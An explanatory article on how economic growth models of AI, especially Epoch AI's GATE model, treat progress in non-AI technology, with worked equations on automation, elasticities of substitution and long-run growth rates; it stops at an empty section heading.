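# Non-AI technological progress in models of AI-driven economic growth

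## What growth models mean by AI and non-AI technology

Economists use models to study how artificial intelligence (AI) could change economic growth. These models are small systems of equations that link workers, machines and knowledge to what an economy produces each year. Their results vary widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes published forecasts in which AI adds as little as 0.1% or as much as 30% to annual growth over the coming decade. Modellers have to specify how AI improves and what happens meanwhile to every other technology, from vaccines to power lines, and they often hold all of it fixed.

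Suppose AI could soon do most mental work, such as programming, accounting, design and much of science, while batteries, robots and drug trials kept improving only at their old pace. The economy might grow faster than a model of AI alone predicts, because a model that holds batteries and robots fixed leaves out the gains from their improvement. It might instead grow more slowly, because even if software can plan a house, something still has to lay the bricks.

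History gives some reason for caution about how much any single technology will raise growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

### The basic equations

A production function is an equation that gives total output for any amounts of the inputs. A textbook version is

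Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and α is a number of about one third. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Two countries with the same machines and the same number of workers can still produce different amounts, and the difference is a difference in A. A better battery, a hardier wheat and a better-run hospital all end up there unless the modeller gives them a place of their own.

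Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that people can increase it by investing output in it. Human workers are not accumulable, so as machines pile up, labour becomes scarce relative to capital. According to Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, rich countries have coped with this scarcity by developing technology that makes each worker more productive, by about 2% a year. They contrast this with an extreme case in which machines can do anything a worker can. The production function is then Y = mK + nL, where m is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year and n is the output of one worker. As long as people save enough, output grows exponentially even if m never rises, because machines make more machines.

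Most models of automation describe the range between today's economy and that extreme in terms of tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a firm can do each task with capital, labour or any mixture of the two, and it picks the cheapest option. When automation proceeds smoothly, a firm switches a task from labour to machines exactly when the two cost the same, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines keep improving quickly while people improve slowly. The paper's example is tilling the soil, which farmers did first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite.

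Better machines have to come from somewhere, and for this economists use an ideas production function, which relates research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new discoveries. A common form is

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × R^λ

where R is research effort and c is a constant. A positive β means that discoveries get harder to find as technology advances. A λ below one means that two research teams achieve less than twice as much as one. In the long run a 1% rise in research effort raises the level of technology by λ/β percent, and this ratio is the returns to research. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the economy as a whole, from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling the research effort eventually leaves technology about 26% better than it would have been, after which growth falls back to its old rate. The payoff to ideas is large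 all the same, because any number of people can use one at once. To equip a million workers takes a million computers, Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, told an audience at the San Francisco Fed, whereas a single new idea can serve them all.

"Explosive growth" has two meanings, and a model can produce one without the other. Forecasters use the term for a rate of growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines it as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous maximum. Ajeya Cotra, in a draft cited by Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, had set a similar threshold for "transformative AI" of 20–30% growth a year, roughly ten times the current rate.

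In mathematics, explosive growth means growth whose rate keeps rising until output would become infinite at a finite date, also called hyperbolic growth. For example, suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size and starts at 3% a year. After 17 years, output has doubled and the growth rate is 6%. After 30 years, output has risen tenfold and the growth rate is 30%. A little after year 33, output in the equation becomes infinite. Something the equation omits, such as a limit on energy or raw materials, would stop a real economy from getting that far. An economy that grew at a steady 35% a year forever would be explosive by the forecasters' definition but not by the mathematical one, because its growth would be exponential.

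### Where AI stops and other technology begins

Nothing in these equations settles which technologies count as AI. The modeller settles it, and modellers differ.

In growth models, AI usually means the software and the chips that run it. *GATE* (2025), for example, is a model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It counts chips, chip factories, data centres, and research on hardware and software as AI, and treats all other equipment as ordinary capital. It does not count power plants, robots or general science as AI. Non-AI technology is then every technology other than AI software and AI computing hardware. Models represent it either as general productivity or as the tools people use in tasks AI does not do.

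Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, put computing power and the software that runs on it in separate groups. They start from the physical premise that any production needs action, which takes energy, and instructions, which are information. Muscles, machines and computing power supply the action. Human thinking and digital software, including AI, supply the instructions. Members of the same group can replace one another, as a digger replaces a man with a shovel, but neither group can produce anything without the other. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses much the same boundary. It groups computing power and robots with physical capital, while humans and AI jointly provide the thinking that directs that capital.

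Whether chips count as AI or non-AI technology affects a model's results. Trammell and Korinek put the returns to research in semiconductors at about 5, compared with one third for the whole economy, so a modeller who counts chips as AI includes a very fast-improving input in AI technology. But the figure of 5 is right only if chip research gained nothing from advances in other industries. If progress in optics, chemistry and precision machinery helped, then some of the apparent progress in AI hardware came from non-AI technology, and a modeller who holds non-AI technology constant should not assume that hardware will keep improving at the same rate.

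Robots are hard to classify under any scheme because their controllers are AI software but their motors, grippers and batteries are not. Jones writes of AI for cognitive tasks and "AI plus advanced robots" for physical ones, which fairly describes this mix. Jones and Tonetti raise an older, related question about whether a better computer is like owning two of the old ones or like giving its user more hours in the day. The answer is not obvious, and it determines whether growth economists attribute the improvement to capital or to labour.

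### Complements

People who write about AI and growth often call AI and other technologies complements. They may mean that progress in one raises the value of the other, that a shortage of one caps output however plentiful the other is, or that discoveries in one speed up research in the other. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others.

Let A now stand for the level of AI and B for the level of all other technology, and let output be

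Y = A × B

Each additional unit of non-AI technology, B, adds A units of output, where A is the level of AI technology, so an improvement in batteries is worth more when AI is better. But B does not limit how far output can grow. If B stays at 1 forever and A rises to 1,000, output also rises to 1,000. If technology outside AI stagnates, this economy loses only the growth that B would have contributed.

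For a cap, the two have to be hard to swap for each other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, and in Y = A × B it is exactly one. If it is one half, and the two technologies have equal weight, the equation becomes

Y = 2AB / (A + B)

With B at 1, raising A from 1 to 10 lifts output from 1 to 1.8. Raising A to 1,000 lifts output only to 1.998, and no level of AI can push it past 2. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution below one between tasks. Every task is then essential, and they note that even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. A weak link is an essential task whose slow improvement limits total output.

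The cap depends heavily on the elasticity. If inputs that account for a share s of all costs became unlimited, output would rise by a factor of (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity and is less than one. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. That figure is consistent with an elasticity of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same replacement would double GDP, and as the elasticity approaches one, the cap disappears.

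The claim about value, by comparison, requires only weak assumptions. Trammell and Korinek prove that with two inputs, constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output) and diminishing returns to capital, more capital always makes an extra worker more valuable. This is true even when the elasticity is above one, so that machines could largely replace workers. It fails only in the limiting case where returns to capital don't diminish, as when machines replace workers perfectly. So a forecaster who knows that AI makes good batteries more valuable can conclude almost nothing about whether bad batteries will hold the economy back.

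Growth models represent the claim about research in the ideas production function. If AI helps scientists in other fields, the growth rate of B depends on A as well as on the number of researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links many sectors in this way, so that research in each makes research in the others more productive. In his talk, Jones imagined AI that designs faster chips, tests robot grippers in simulation and helps to invent medicines, and added that some steps still need experiments in the real world. This kind of link can exist without a cap on output. For example, AI could shorten the search for a drug that patients then take without any AI. A cap on output can also exist without a research link, since a data centre stops without electricity even though power plant engineering may contribute nothing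 to AI research.

### Substitutes

"Substitutes" can also mean that two technologies do the same job. Radio tags on every parcel and a camera with image-recognition software can both track goods in a warehouse, so a firm with excellent tags has less use for the camera. Modellers represent this with an elasticity of substitution above one or, for a single task, by adding the two contributions.

It can also mean that two technologies compete for the same resources. In *GATE*, each year's output is divided among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and all other capital, so money spent on a data centre cannot also be spent on a railway. Even complementary technologies can compete for funds. Data centres and power plants are complements because a shortage of electricity limits how much computing the chips can do, but both draw on the same savings and some of the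 same construction workers.

### Omitted progress and omitted requirements

A model that leaves out non-AI technology can project too much growth or too little. Projected growth is too low when the model omits improvements in non-AI technology that would add to output. Crops, batteries and surgery would have kept improving without AI, and AI may make them improve faster. Epoch AI holds TFP constant in *GATE* and warns that ignoring what AI might do for general research and productivity could make its estimates "excessively conservative".

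An omitted requirement is a non-AI technology that AI needs to do a task but that the model assumes already exists. It makes projected growth too high, because AI takes over the task in the model before it could do so in practice. For example, Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that their production function treats energy and raw materials as "given for free" and in infinite supply, or at least cheap enough never to become a bottleneck. This assumption about non-AI technology may prove harmless if solar power becomes abundant, but the model's growth rates depend on it.

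A hypothetical example illustrates both errors. Half of an economy's tasks are mental and half are physical, with an elasticity of substitution of one half between them. Over twenty years, AI makes the mental tasks ten times as productive. If suitable robots let the same software make the physical tasks ten times as productive too, output rises tenfold, or 12% a year. If the robots do not exist and the tools for physical work do not improve, output rises by a factor of 1.8, or 3% a year. If those tools improve by 1% a year, as they might have without AI, output rises by a factor of 2.2, or 4% a year. Growth in this last case is faster than in a model that holds the tools fixed, but far slower than in a model that assumes the robots exist.

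A model can make both errors about a single technology, such as robotics. If it holds TFP constant, it omits the progress of factory robots that get a little better every year. If it also lets AI nurse patients or rewire houses as soon as the AI has enough computing power, it omits a requirement, which is a robot that can do those jobs. Correcting only the omitted progress raises a projection that may already have been too high.

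## How the GATE model leaves non-AI technology out

Epoch AI knowingly made both errors when it built GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and its staff have written openly about each. A quantity is "endogenous" if the model calculates it from its own equations, and "exogenous" if the modeller sets it from outside. In GATE, progress in chips and AI software is endogenous, while progress in every other technology is exogenous, and Epoch AI set it to zero.

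### From investment to output

GATE simulates the world economy year by year from 2025. Each year, an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on hardware and software. By default, the planner knows exactly how automation will unfold.

Hardware research raises the number of calculations that a dollar buys, and software research raises what each calculation achieves. GATE multiplies physical computing power by software efficiency to get "effective compute", its single measure of AI resources. Both kinds of research follow the ideas production function, with spending as the measure of research effort. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the default returns to research are 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Returns that stay above one lead to hyperbolic growth, so Epoch AI capped efficiency, by default at 100,000 times the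 starting level for hardware and 10,000 times for software.

The planner next divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them. Training increases the range of tasks that AI can do. About 10% of tasks are automated at the start, and this share stays constant until training passes a threshold. The share then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in training, reaching 100% when training is about 60 billion times the size of the largest run at the start of the simulation. Running the systems creates "digital workers". Their number in any task is the computing power the planner assigns to it, divided by the computing power needed to match one human. By default, matching a human at the hardest task takes a billion times as much computing power as at the easiest.

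Digital workers raise output, and the planner spends part of it on more hardware and research. More tasks can then be automated, output rises again, and the cycle repeats.

### Where general productivity sits

The *GATE* paper gives the production function as

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

Here Y is world output, K is capital other than computing hardware, F is a fixed supply of land and natural resources, and T is the combined labour of humans and AI. By default α is 0.35 and μ is zero, so F drops out and the equation becomes Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35. This is the textbook function with T in place of human labour.

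T combines the work done in all the economy's tasks, which Epoch AI arranges on a line from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest):

T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

T_i is the amount of work done in task i, and the integral adds up the tasks. ρ sets how easily one task can replace another. Its default of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so every task is essential. T_i is L_i + N_i in an automated task and L_i in any other, where L_i is the number of human workers and N_i the number of digital workers.

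The tasks left to humans limit how much output can grow. Suppose AI takes over 30% of tasks in an economy that had no automation before. Digital workers are unlimited in those tasks, and all the humans move to the other 70%. T then rises about 2.5-fold. Output rises 1.8-fold if capital stays the same, and 2.5-fold once capital has grown in proportion to T.

The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), which Epoch AI holds at its starting value for the whole simulation and leaves out of the equation in the documentation. Ordinary capital can therefore increase in quantity but not in quality. For example, the simulated world of 2050 may have far more tractors than today's, but they would be no better than those of 2025. Without AI, this economy would in the long run grow only as fast as its population, by default 0.25% a year, whereas the world economy has recently grown by about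 3% a year on average.

GATE's productivity term, A, stays fixed even after AI has learned to do research. The model counts a million AI chemists as a million extra workers, and their discoveries don't make anyone else more productive.

### Why Epoch AI held productivity fixed

The *GATE* paper lists the lack of non-AI progress first among the model's structural limitations. It says this omission may make the model's estimates too conservative, and that the model cannot represent AI's effect on general research and productivity. Economists who work on AI and growth have studied that effect extensively.

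The main reason for accepting these costs is mathematical. If A responded to research and AI did research, more output would buy more AI, more AI would raise A, and a higher A would raise output. Under many settings growth would become hyperbolic, and consumption would have no upper bound. That is a problem for the planner, who has to choose the plan that gives people the most wellbeing over time. GATE measures one person's wellbeing in a year as

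(c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

where c is consumption per person and η says how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The planner adds up these amounts for the whole population and gives later years less weight.

With η at one, the lowest value the website allows, the formula becomes a logarithm. Infinite consumption would then have infinite value, and the planner could not rank two plans that both reached it. The default of 1.45 reduces this problem because it puts a ceiling on wellbeing. But the plan must also cover the years after output became infinite, and the equations would give no level of output for those years. To find the plan, a computer starts with a guess at five decisions for each of 160 years, then adjusts these 800 numbers until wellbeing stops rising. This method requires finite output in every year. Epoch AI adds that a model with such growth would probably need explicit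 limits on energy, heat and raw materials.

This explains only part of the omission. Hardware research in GATE, with returns of 5.2, could cause the same runaway growth, and Epoch AI dealt with it by adding a ceiling. A ceiling on A might also work, although it is hard to say how high it should be. The problem also arises only when A responds to research. If A rose by 1% a year regardless of research, as it might have without AI, output would never become infinite at a finite date. Epoch AI left out this ordinary progress too, to keep the model simple and the computation manageable.

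Fixed productivity also affects growth after AI can do every task. Labour can then be accumulated, so machines and digital workers can increase together, as in Trammell and Korinek's extreme case, and the growth rate levels off. The GATE paper describes this plateau as a frequent prediction of models that rely only on accumulating inputs. It proposes adding research outside AI partly to test whether the plateau would remain. It might not, since even a slow, steady rise in A would keep raising the growth rate. Epoch AI warns that GATE probably predicts poorly near and after full automation. For example, the planner stops training AI once no tasks are left to automate.

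### Digital workers without bodies

The equation T_i = L_i + N_i contains the opposite omission, because the number of digital workers, N_i, depends only on computing power and software. Once training has gone far enough, a data centre in the model can replace bricklayers, nurses and miners without any machinery to do the physical work. Epoch AI acknowledged in its announcement of *GATE* that the model lets disembodied AI replace people perfectly in every task, whereas real AI would probably need extra equipment such as robots.

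Ordinary capital, K, partly limits what digital workers can produce. If T rises a hundredfold while K stays the same, output rises only twentyfold. But K is a single stock, so in the model an office block is as useful to a digital bricklayer as a robot of the same price. The elasticity of substitution between T and K is one, so a shortage of machines slows the growth of output but never caps its level.

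Epoch AI expected the difference between manual and mental work to matter a lot, because AI had progressed more slowly in the physical world. It left the difference out of GATE partly because including it would have taken a lot of computation, and partly because it had no good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or of how robots would factor into production.

The economist Ben Golub objects to the term "digital workers" in a largely admiring review that Epoch AI posted. He doubts that anyone accumulates such workers, since a user switches a copy of an AI system on and off as needed. He thinks ideas and specialised physical capital accumulate instead. Golub does not mention robots, but a modeller who described production this way would have to specify the equipment each task requires, which for bricklaying would include more than chips.

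### What GATE projects

In the announcement, Epoch AI reported that growth during automation ran at 2 to 20 times its historical average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who had both worked on the model and were surprised by its results, gave more detail three months later in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Under the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, the forecasters' threshold for explosive growth, requires AI to automate between 50% and 70% of tasks.

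These growth rates occur during a rapid transition. Five years of 20% growth multiply output by about 2.5, the most that unlimited AI in 30% of tasks could achieve in the earlier calculation. An economy that stopped automating at that point could not grow this fast for long. The economy in GATE grows so fast because the next tasks are already being automated and the planner is investing heavily.

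For 2027, only two years after the simulation begins, the default settings give growth of 23%. Potlogea and Ho call this "far too aggressive to be plausible". Epoch AI had already built three optional frictions to restrain the model:

- Investors in AI research capture only part of its benefits, so they spend less on it.
- Investors are unsure how far automation can go. In the version that Potlogea and Ho ran, they see a 50% chance that it will stop at 30% of tasks.
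- Workers whose task AI takes over never move to another one. By default they all move at once and at no cost.

With all three enabled, the economy grows 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. East Asian economies reached similar rates at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive, as the forecasters define it, around full automation.

GATE's figures for investment are even further from reality. The planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho attribute the figure to the potential payoff. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that, so it may be worth spending an enormous sum to get such AI sooner. The first two frictions together reduce first-year investment in AI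 from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho list possible reasons for the gap, including fear of regulation and uncertainty about the cost of automating physical tasks, but say that they cannot identify the main one.

The lack of robots in GATE probably explains some of the model's huge AI investment. If computing power could replace only mental work, buying computing power alone would bring a smaller return. The announcement cites this investment as an example of the unrealistic results caused by the model's limitations.

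### Which omission is larger

GATE's projection for 2027 is clearly too high, but that does not show that missing robots distort the model more than missing progress does. The total error has at least three parts. Missing robots push the projection up, missing progress pulls it down, and GATE's other simplifications may push it either way. Suppose growth in 2027 turns out to be 3%, so that the projection is 20 points too high. Missing robots might have added 21 points and missing progress removed 1. Or missing robots might have added 5 and missing progress removed 10, while other assumptions, such as a planner with perfect foresight and no delay in adopting AI, added 25. In the second case, missing progress distorts the projection more than missing robots do.

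Runs with the frictions do not help compare the two omissions, because the frictions change only how much people invest and whether workers switch tasks. These runs still leave out general progress (growth in A) and the need for robots. A modeller would have to run GATE with and without each of these features, keeping everything else the same.

Users of the website can approximate half of this test. If physical tasks make up half of all tasks, capping automation at 50% roughly represents a world without robots. T could then rise at most 5.8-fold from its level in an economy without automation, even if every office worker moved to physical work. Users can't run the other half of the test, because the documentation lists no setting for TFP.

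Which of the two errors is larger may also depend on the date. TFP growth of 1% a year adds 2% to output over two years and 35% over thirty. But a shortage of robots probably matters most at first, before factories have had time to build them. An overestimate for 2027 is therefore weak evidence about which error will be larger in 2050.

Outside reviewers disagree on whether GATE is too fast or too slow. In *Comments from Ryan*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found the website's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He thinks Epoch AI made "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring superhuman AI. One of his complaints concerns technology outside AI, where advanced systems might greatly speed up the building of chip factories, or even find a way to make chips without today's supply chain.

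The economists Benzell and Fradkin came to nearly the opposite view in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. They put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. With the most pessimistic settings the website would accept, Benzell still got 10% growth in 2030, and complained that a useful model should at least allow for AI not taking off.

Benzell and Fradkin nevertheless found both omissions. Fradkin called the model in one sense "not optimistic enough", because its AI never invents new technology or makes existing machines more efficient. AI could make a real warehouse more efficient, for instance, by deciding when to run the heating and cooling. Benzell added that AI is most useful in tasks that machines already do, and GATE cannot represent this. They also thought Epoch AI had paid too little attention to physical equipment. Full automation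 might require replacing nearly all of today's capital, and Fradkin pointed out that the world has not yet finished electrifying its cars.

Their doubts about 2027 come mainly from the time this would take. Benzell supposed that, without new equipment, AI could take over the work people can do remotely, which is about a quarter of all work. For growth to reach 20% by 2027, AI would have to automate all of it almost immediately. This is a good argument against the near-term projection, but it has little bearing on later decades, when there would have been time to build robots and improve other technologies.

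Golub raises a complication for both omissions. GATE has a fixed list of tasks and a fixed ρ, but new technology can create new work for people, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. Progress outside AI would then both raise output and add a task that AI cannot do.

Potlogea and Ho count criticism from both sides among their reasons for taking GATE's results seriously. This is a weak reason, since errors in opposite directions need not be the same size. Their better reason is that growth still accelerated sharply with all three frictions switched on. But AI could do physical work without robots in those runs too, so the runs cannot show that growth would still accelerate if robots were scarce. Potlogea and Ho claim only qualitative lessons, and conclude that people should not be confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it is impossible.

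### Later versions

Epoch AI had not announced a version that corrects either omission by late November 2026. In the documentation, it still described TFP as constant and promised to try to model it more realistically in future versions. It also still cautioned that GATE ignores bottlenecks in particular tasks, such as physical tasks that need robots, and that the model's outputs depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch AI's forecasts. In its report on its work in 2025, Epoch AI (2026) said that further work included calibrating GATE with real-world data and adjusting its equations to give realistic predictions. Other modellers have let AI raise TFP, as in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026).

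## What steady progress outside AI adds to a growth projection

A modeller can work out how much constant TFP lowers a growth projection without deciding whether AI will speed up research in other fields. Suppose that TFP, the A in the equations, rises by 1% a year whatever happens in AI. The examples that follow illustrate how the equations behave and are not forecasts.

A rate of 1% is close to the average of 1.2% a year that Jones and Tonetti report for TFP growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023. But that average includes the gains from earlier automation. They estimate that if firms had stopped moving tasks from people to machines in 1950, at least 87% of the growth would have disappeared. AI may now do some of the automating that other machines would have done, so adding the full 1.2% to a model of AI automation may count part of it twice.

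### Partial automation with an elasticity of one

The arithmetic is simplest when tasks have an elasticity of substitution of one. Labour's share of costs is 1 − α, and AI takes over a fraction f of the tasks behind that share. Capital, which now includes the computers that run AI, does those tasks, so the production function becomes

Y = A × K^(α + f(1−α)) × L^((1−α)(1−f))

Output growth is the growth rate of A, plus the growth rates of capital and labour, each multiplied by its exponent. If people save a constant share of output, capital in the long run grows as fast as output does. Replacing capital growth with output growth and solving gives

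long-run growth of output per person = g_A / ((1−α)(1−f))

where g_A is the growth rate of A. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reach the same result from a model of automation that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. They explain it by a multiplier. Better technology raises output, people save part of the extra output as new machines, and the machines raise output again. The more of the work machines do, the stronger this feedback becomes.

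With a labour share of 0.6 and no AI, technological progress of 1% a year produces long-run growth of 1.7% per person. If AI takes over half of the labour tasks, growth rises to 3.3%, and if it takes over 90%, to 16.7%. Without this progress, long-run growth per person is zero in all three cases, so a modeller who left it out would conclude that automating 90% of labour tasks has no lasting effect on the growth rate.

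However, the economy would take more than a century to reach 16.7%. Capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ, where s is the share of output that people save and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With s at 25% and δ at 5%, capital can grow by 16.7% a year only if each dollar of it yields 87 cents of output a year. Before AI, each dollar yields 27 cents. That yield cannot rise faster than A, because adding capital per worker only lowers it. If A grows by 1% a year, the yield takes at least 118 years to rise from 27 to 87 cents.

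If population is constant, the gap between K/Y and its long-run value shrinks each year by a fraction g_A + (1−α)(1−f)δ. Half of the gap closes in 17 years when AI does none of the labour tasks, in 28 years when it does half of them, and in 53 years when it does 90%. Growth therefore takes longest to approach its long-run rate in the settings where that rate is highest.

The table shows growth after 30 years. The economy starts at its long-run growth rate of 1.7%. AI then takes over its share of tasks all at once, at the point where machines and people cost the same, so that output does not jump.

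| Share of labour tasks AI takes over | Growth after 30 years, A fixed | Growth after 30 years, A rising 1% a year | Long-run growth, A rising 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 4.4% | 16.7% |

If AI does 90% of the labour tasks, leaving out the 1% annual growth in non-AI technology (A) lowers the projected growth rate by 3 percentage points after 30 years, and eventually by 16.7 points. By year 30, A has risen by 35%, but output is 81% higher than it would have been with A fixed, because there are also more machines.

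History gives a good reason to distrust the highest of these numbers. Aghion and colleagues point out that Zeira's model implies growth and capital's share of income should have been rising ever since the Industrial Revolution, as machines took over more work. But in the United States both stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. One possible explanation, which they take from work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invented new tasks as quickly as they automated old ones. Another is that the elasticity is below one.

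The long-run zeros also hold only if AI's own machines don't improve. Trammell and Korinek describe an example by the economist Robin Hanson in which the productivity of capital doubles every two years, a rate based on past improvement in computer chips. Growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year once machines become cheap enough to replace workers. A model with progress that fast can project rapid growth without any contribution from other technology, at least until chips reach their physical limits.

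### Full automation

If AI and other machines can do every task, labour drops out of the equation and output is simply

Y = A × K

Each unit of capital now produces A units of output a year, and capital grows at the rate sA − δ. Suppose again that people save a quarter of output and that 5% of capital wears out each year. Let A start at one third. If A stays fixed, capital and output grow by 3.3% a year forever. This is the plateau that GATE reaches after full automation.

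If A rises by 1% a year, a unit of capital produces about 0.45 units of output after 30 years instead of 0.33. By then, capital is growing by about 6.2% a year and output by about 7.2%, because output also gains directly from the rise in A. Both rates keep rising because better machines build their successors faster. Trammell and Korinek explain the mechanism with an extreme version in which the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

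The gap between the two projections opens slowly. Output is 15% higher after 10 years than it would have been with A fixed. It is about twice as high after 30 years and more than ten times as high after 60.

Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, so growth is not explosive in the mathematical sense. It eventually becomes explosive in the forecasters' sense, but in this example the growth rate takes about 140 years to pass 30%.

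The plateau depends heavily on the starting value of A. If a unit of capital produced a quarter of its value each year instead of a third, growth with A fixed would fall from 3.3% to 1.25%. Steady progress of 1% a year would raise A from a quarter to a third in 29 years. A modeller who is unsure how productive a fully automated economy would be therefore has a further reason not to hold A fixed.

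A constant saving rate is a strong assumption over such long periods, since people who are getting rich quickly might save less and so slow the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek show that growth would still accelerate under the usual model of how people value consumption, in which the parameter η is constant. With A rising at a constant rate, the return on saving grows so fast that people still do best by saving enough for growth to keep accelerating. The acceleration would end only if η rose quickly enough as people got richer, and GATE holds η constant.

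A fixed supply of land has a larger effect. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which land receives 5% of income and machines can do all human work, so capital's share rises from 33% to 95%. The formula for partial automation applies again, with land in place of the tasks left to people. If A rises by 1% a year, long-run growth goes from 1.5% to 20%, but it doesn't accelerate forever, as it would without land. If A is fixed, growth eventually stops, because ever more machines share the same land. If a GATE user gives land any weight, the model's long-run growth therefore depends entirely on the progress that Epoch AI omitted.

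### When the other tasks limit output

With an elasticity below one, AI cannot make up for slow progress elsewhere. Let X be the output of the tasks AI does and Z the output of all other tasks, with equal weights:

Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*GATE* sets ρ to −0.65 by default. If X and Z both start at 1 and X grows without limit, X^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches 2^(1/0.65) × Z. Unlimited AI output therefore raises the total to at most 2.9 times its starting level, and any further growth has to come from Z.

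Suppose AI tasks improve by 20% a year. At first, total output grows by about 9% a year. If the other tasks never improve, growth falls to about 4% by year 10 and 0.5% by year 30, and almost stops by year 60. If they improve by 1% a year, growth is about 5% in year 10 and 1.6% in year 30, and it settles at 1%. Output after 60 years is then 5.3 times its starting level, compared with 2.9 times if the other tasks never improve.

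Trammell and Korinek give the general rule that when strongly complementary inputs improve at different rates, output growth converges to the rate of the slowest-improving one. They note that economists sometimes call this the Baumol condition, after William Baumol, who studied why people spend a growing share of their income on services such as live entertainment.

In GATE, the limit applies to the combined labour of humans and AI, and ordinary capital can still accumulate. Therefore, as long as people have to do some fixed set of tasks, output per person would grow by about 1.5% a year in the long run if A rises by 1% a year.

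Growth can continue without other technological progress if AI keeps taking over new tasks. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, non-AI technology (A) is constant, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at about 2% a year, even though people do an ever smaller share of the tasks. Each round of automation frees workers to concentrate on the remaining tasks, which has the same effect as making them more productive. Leaving out other progress therefore reduces long-run growth to zero only if automation stops before it is complete or slows down too much. Nobody knows how fast AI will automate the last tasks, so relying on it to sustain growth is a strong assumption.

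It is also unclear how fast the other tasks improve. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines can never do some tasks, long-run growth equals the rate at which people get better at those tasks. They estimate that in US private business since 1950, workers' improvement at the tasks people still do, together with all sources of progress other than better machines, added nothing (at most −0.1% a year).

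The estimate depends on how quickly firms automated in the past, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT to classify tasks decade by decade. If firms automated at half the measured speed, the upper limit rises to 1.1% a year. So 1% is near the top of the range for work that people do without machines. That figure is easier to defend for work that people do with tools, such as surgery or plumbing, because the tools can improve even if the people using them don't.

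### Total growth and growth due to AI

Leaving out non-AI progress of 1% a year initially lowers projected growth by at most 1 percentage point in all of these examples. After 30 years, the reduction is about 1 point when other tasks limit output. With an elasticity of one, it is 2 points if AI has taken over half of the labour tasks and 3 points if it has taken over 90%. Under full automation, the reduction is 4 points and still growing.

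Steady progress outside AI hardly affects a projection like GATE's 23% growth for 2027, but it matters far more for the 2050s. GATE resembles an economy in which other tasks limit output until full automation, and one with Y = A × K afterwards, so the error from leaving out this progress would be modest at first and then keep growing. Jones expects large gains from AI only after the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit output, are gone. If that takes many decades, the years with the largest error are also far off.

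How much the omission matters also depends on the question. Planning a pension system requires a projection of total economic growth, while judging how much AI matters requires comparing growth with and without AI, with other technology improving in both cases.

When other tasks limit output, a model with no non-AI progress underestimates total output but estimates AI's effect almost correctly. In the example above, output after 30 years is 3.7 times its starting level. Without AI, if both kinds of task had improved by 1% a year, it would have been 1.35 times that level, so AI multiplies output by 2.76. A model with no progress in the other tasks puts this multiple at 2.78, which is less than 1% too high, although its forecast of total output is 25% too low.

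With an elasticity of one, the estimate of AI's effect is also wrong. If AI takes over half of the labour tasks and A rises by 1% a year, long-run growth is 3.3% with AI and 1.7% without it, so AI adds 1.7 points after rounding. If A is fixed, AI adds nothing to long-run growth. Neither AI nor other technology would produce those 1.7 points alone, so any division of them between the two is a matter of convention.

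Full automation gives a similar result. After 30 years, growth with AI is 7.2% if A is rising, about 5.5 points more than the long-run rate without AI. If A is fixed, AI appears to add only 3.3 points.

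## When AI speeds up research outside AI

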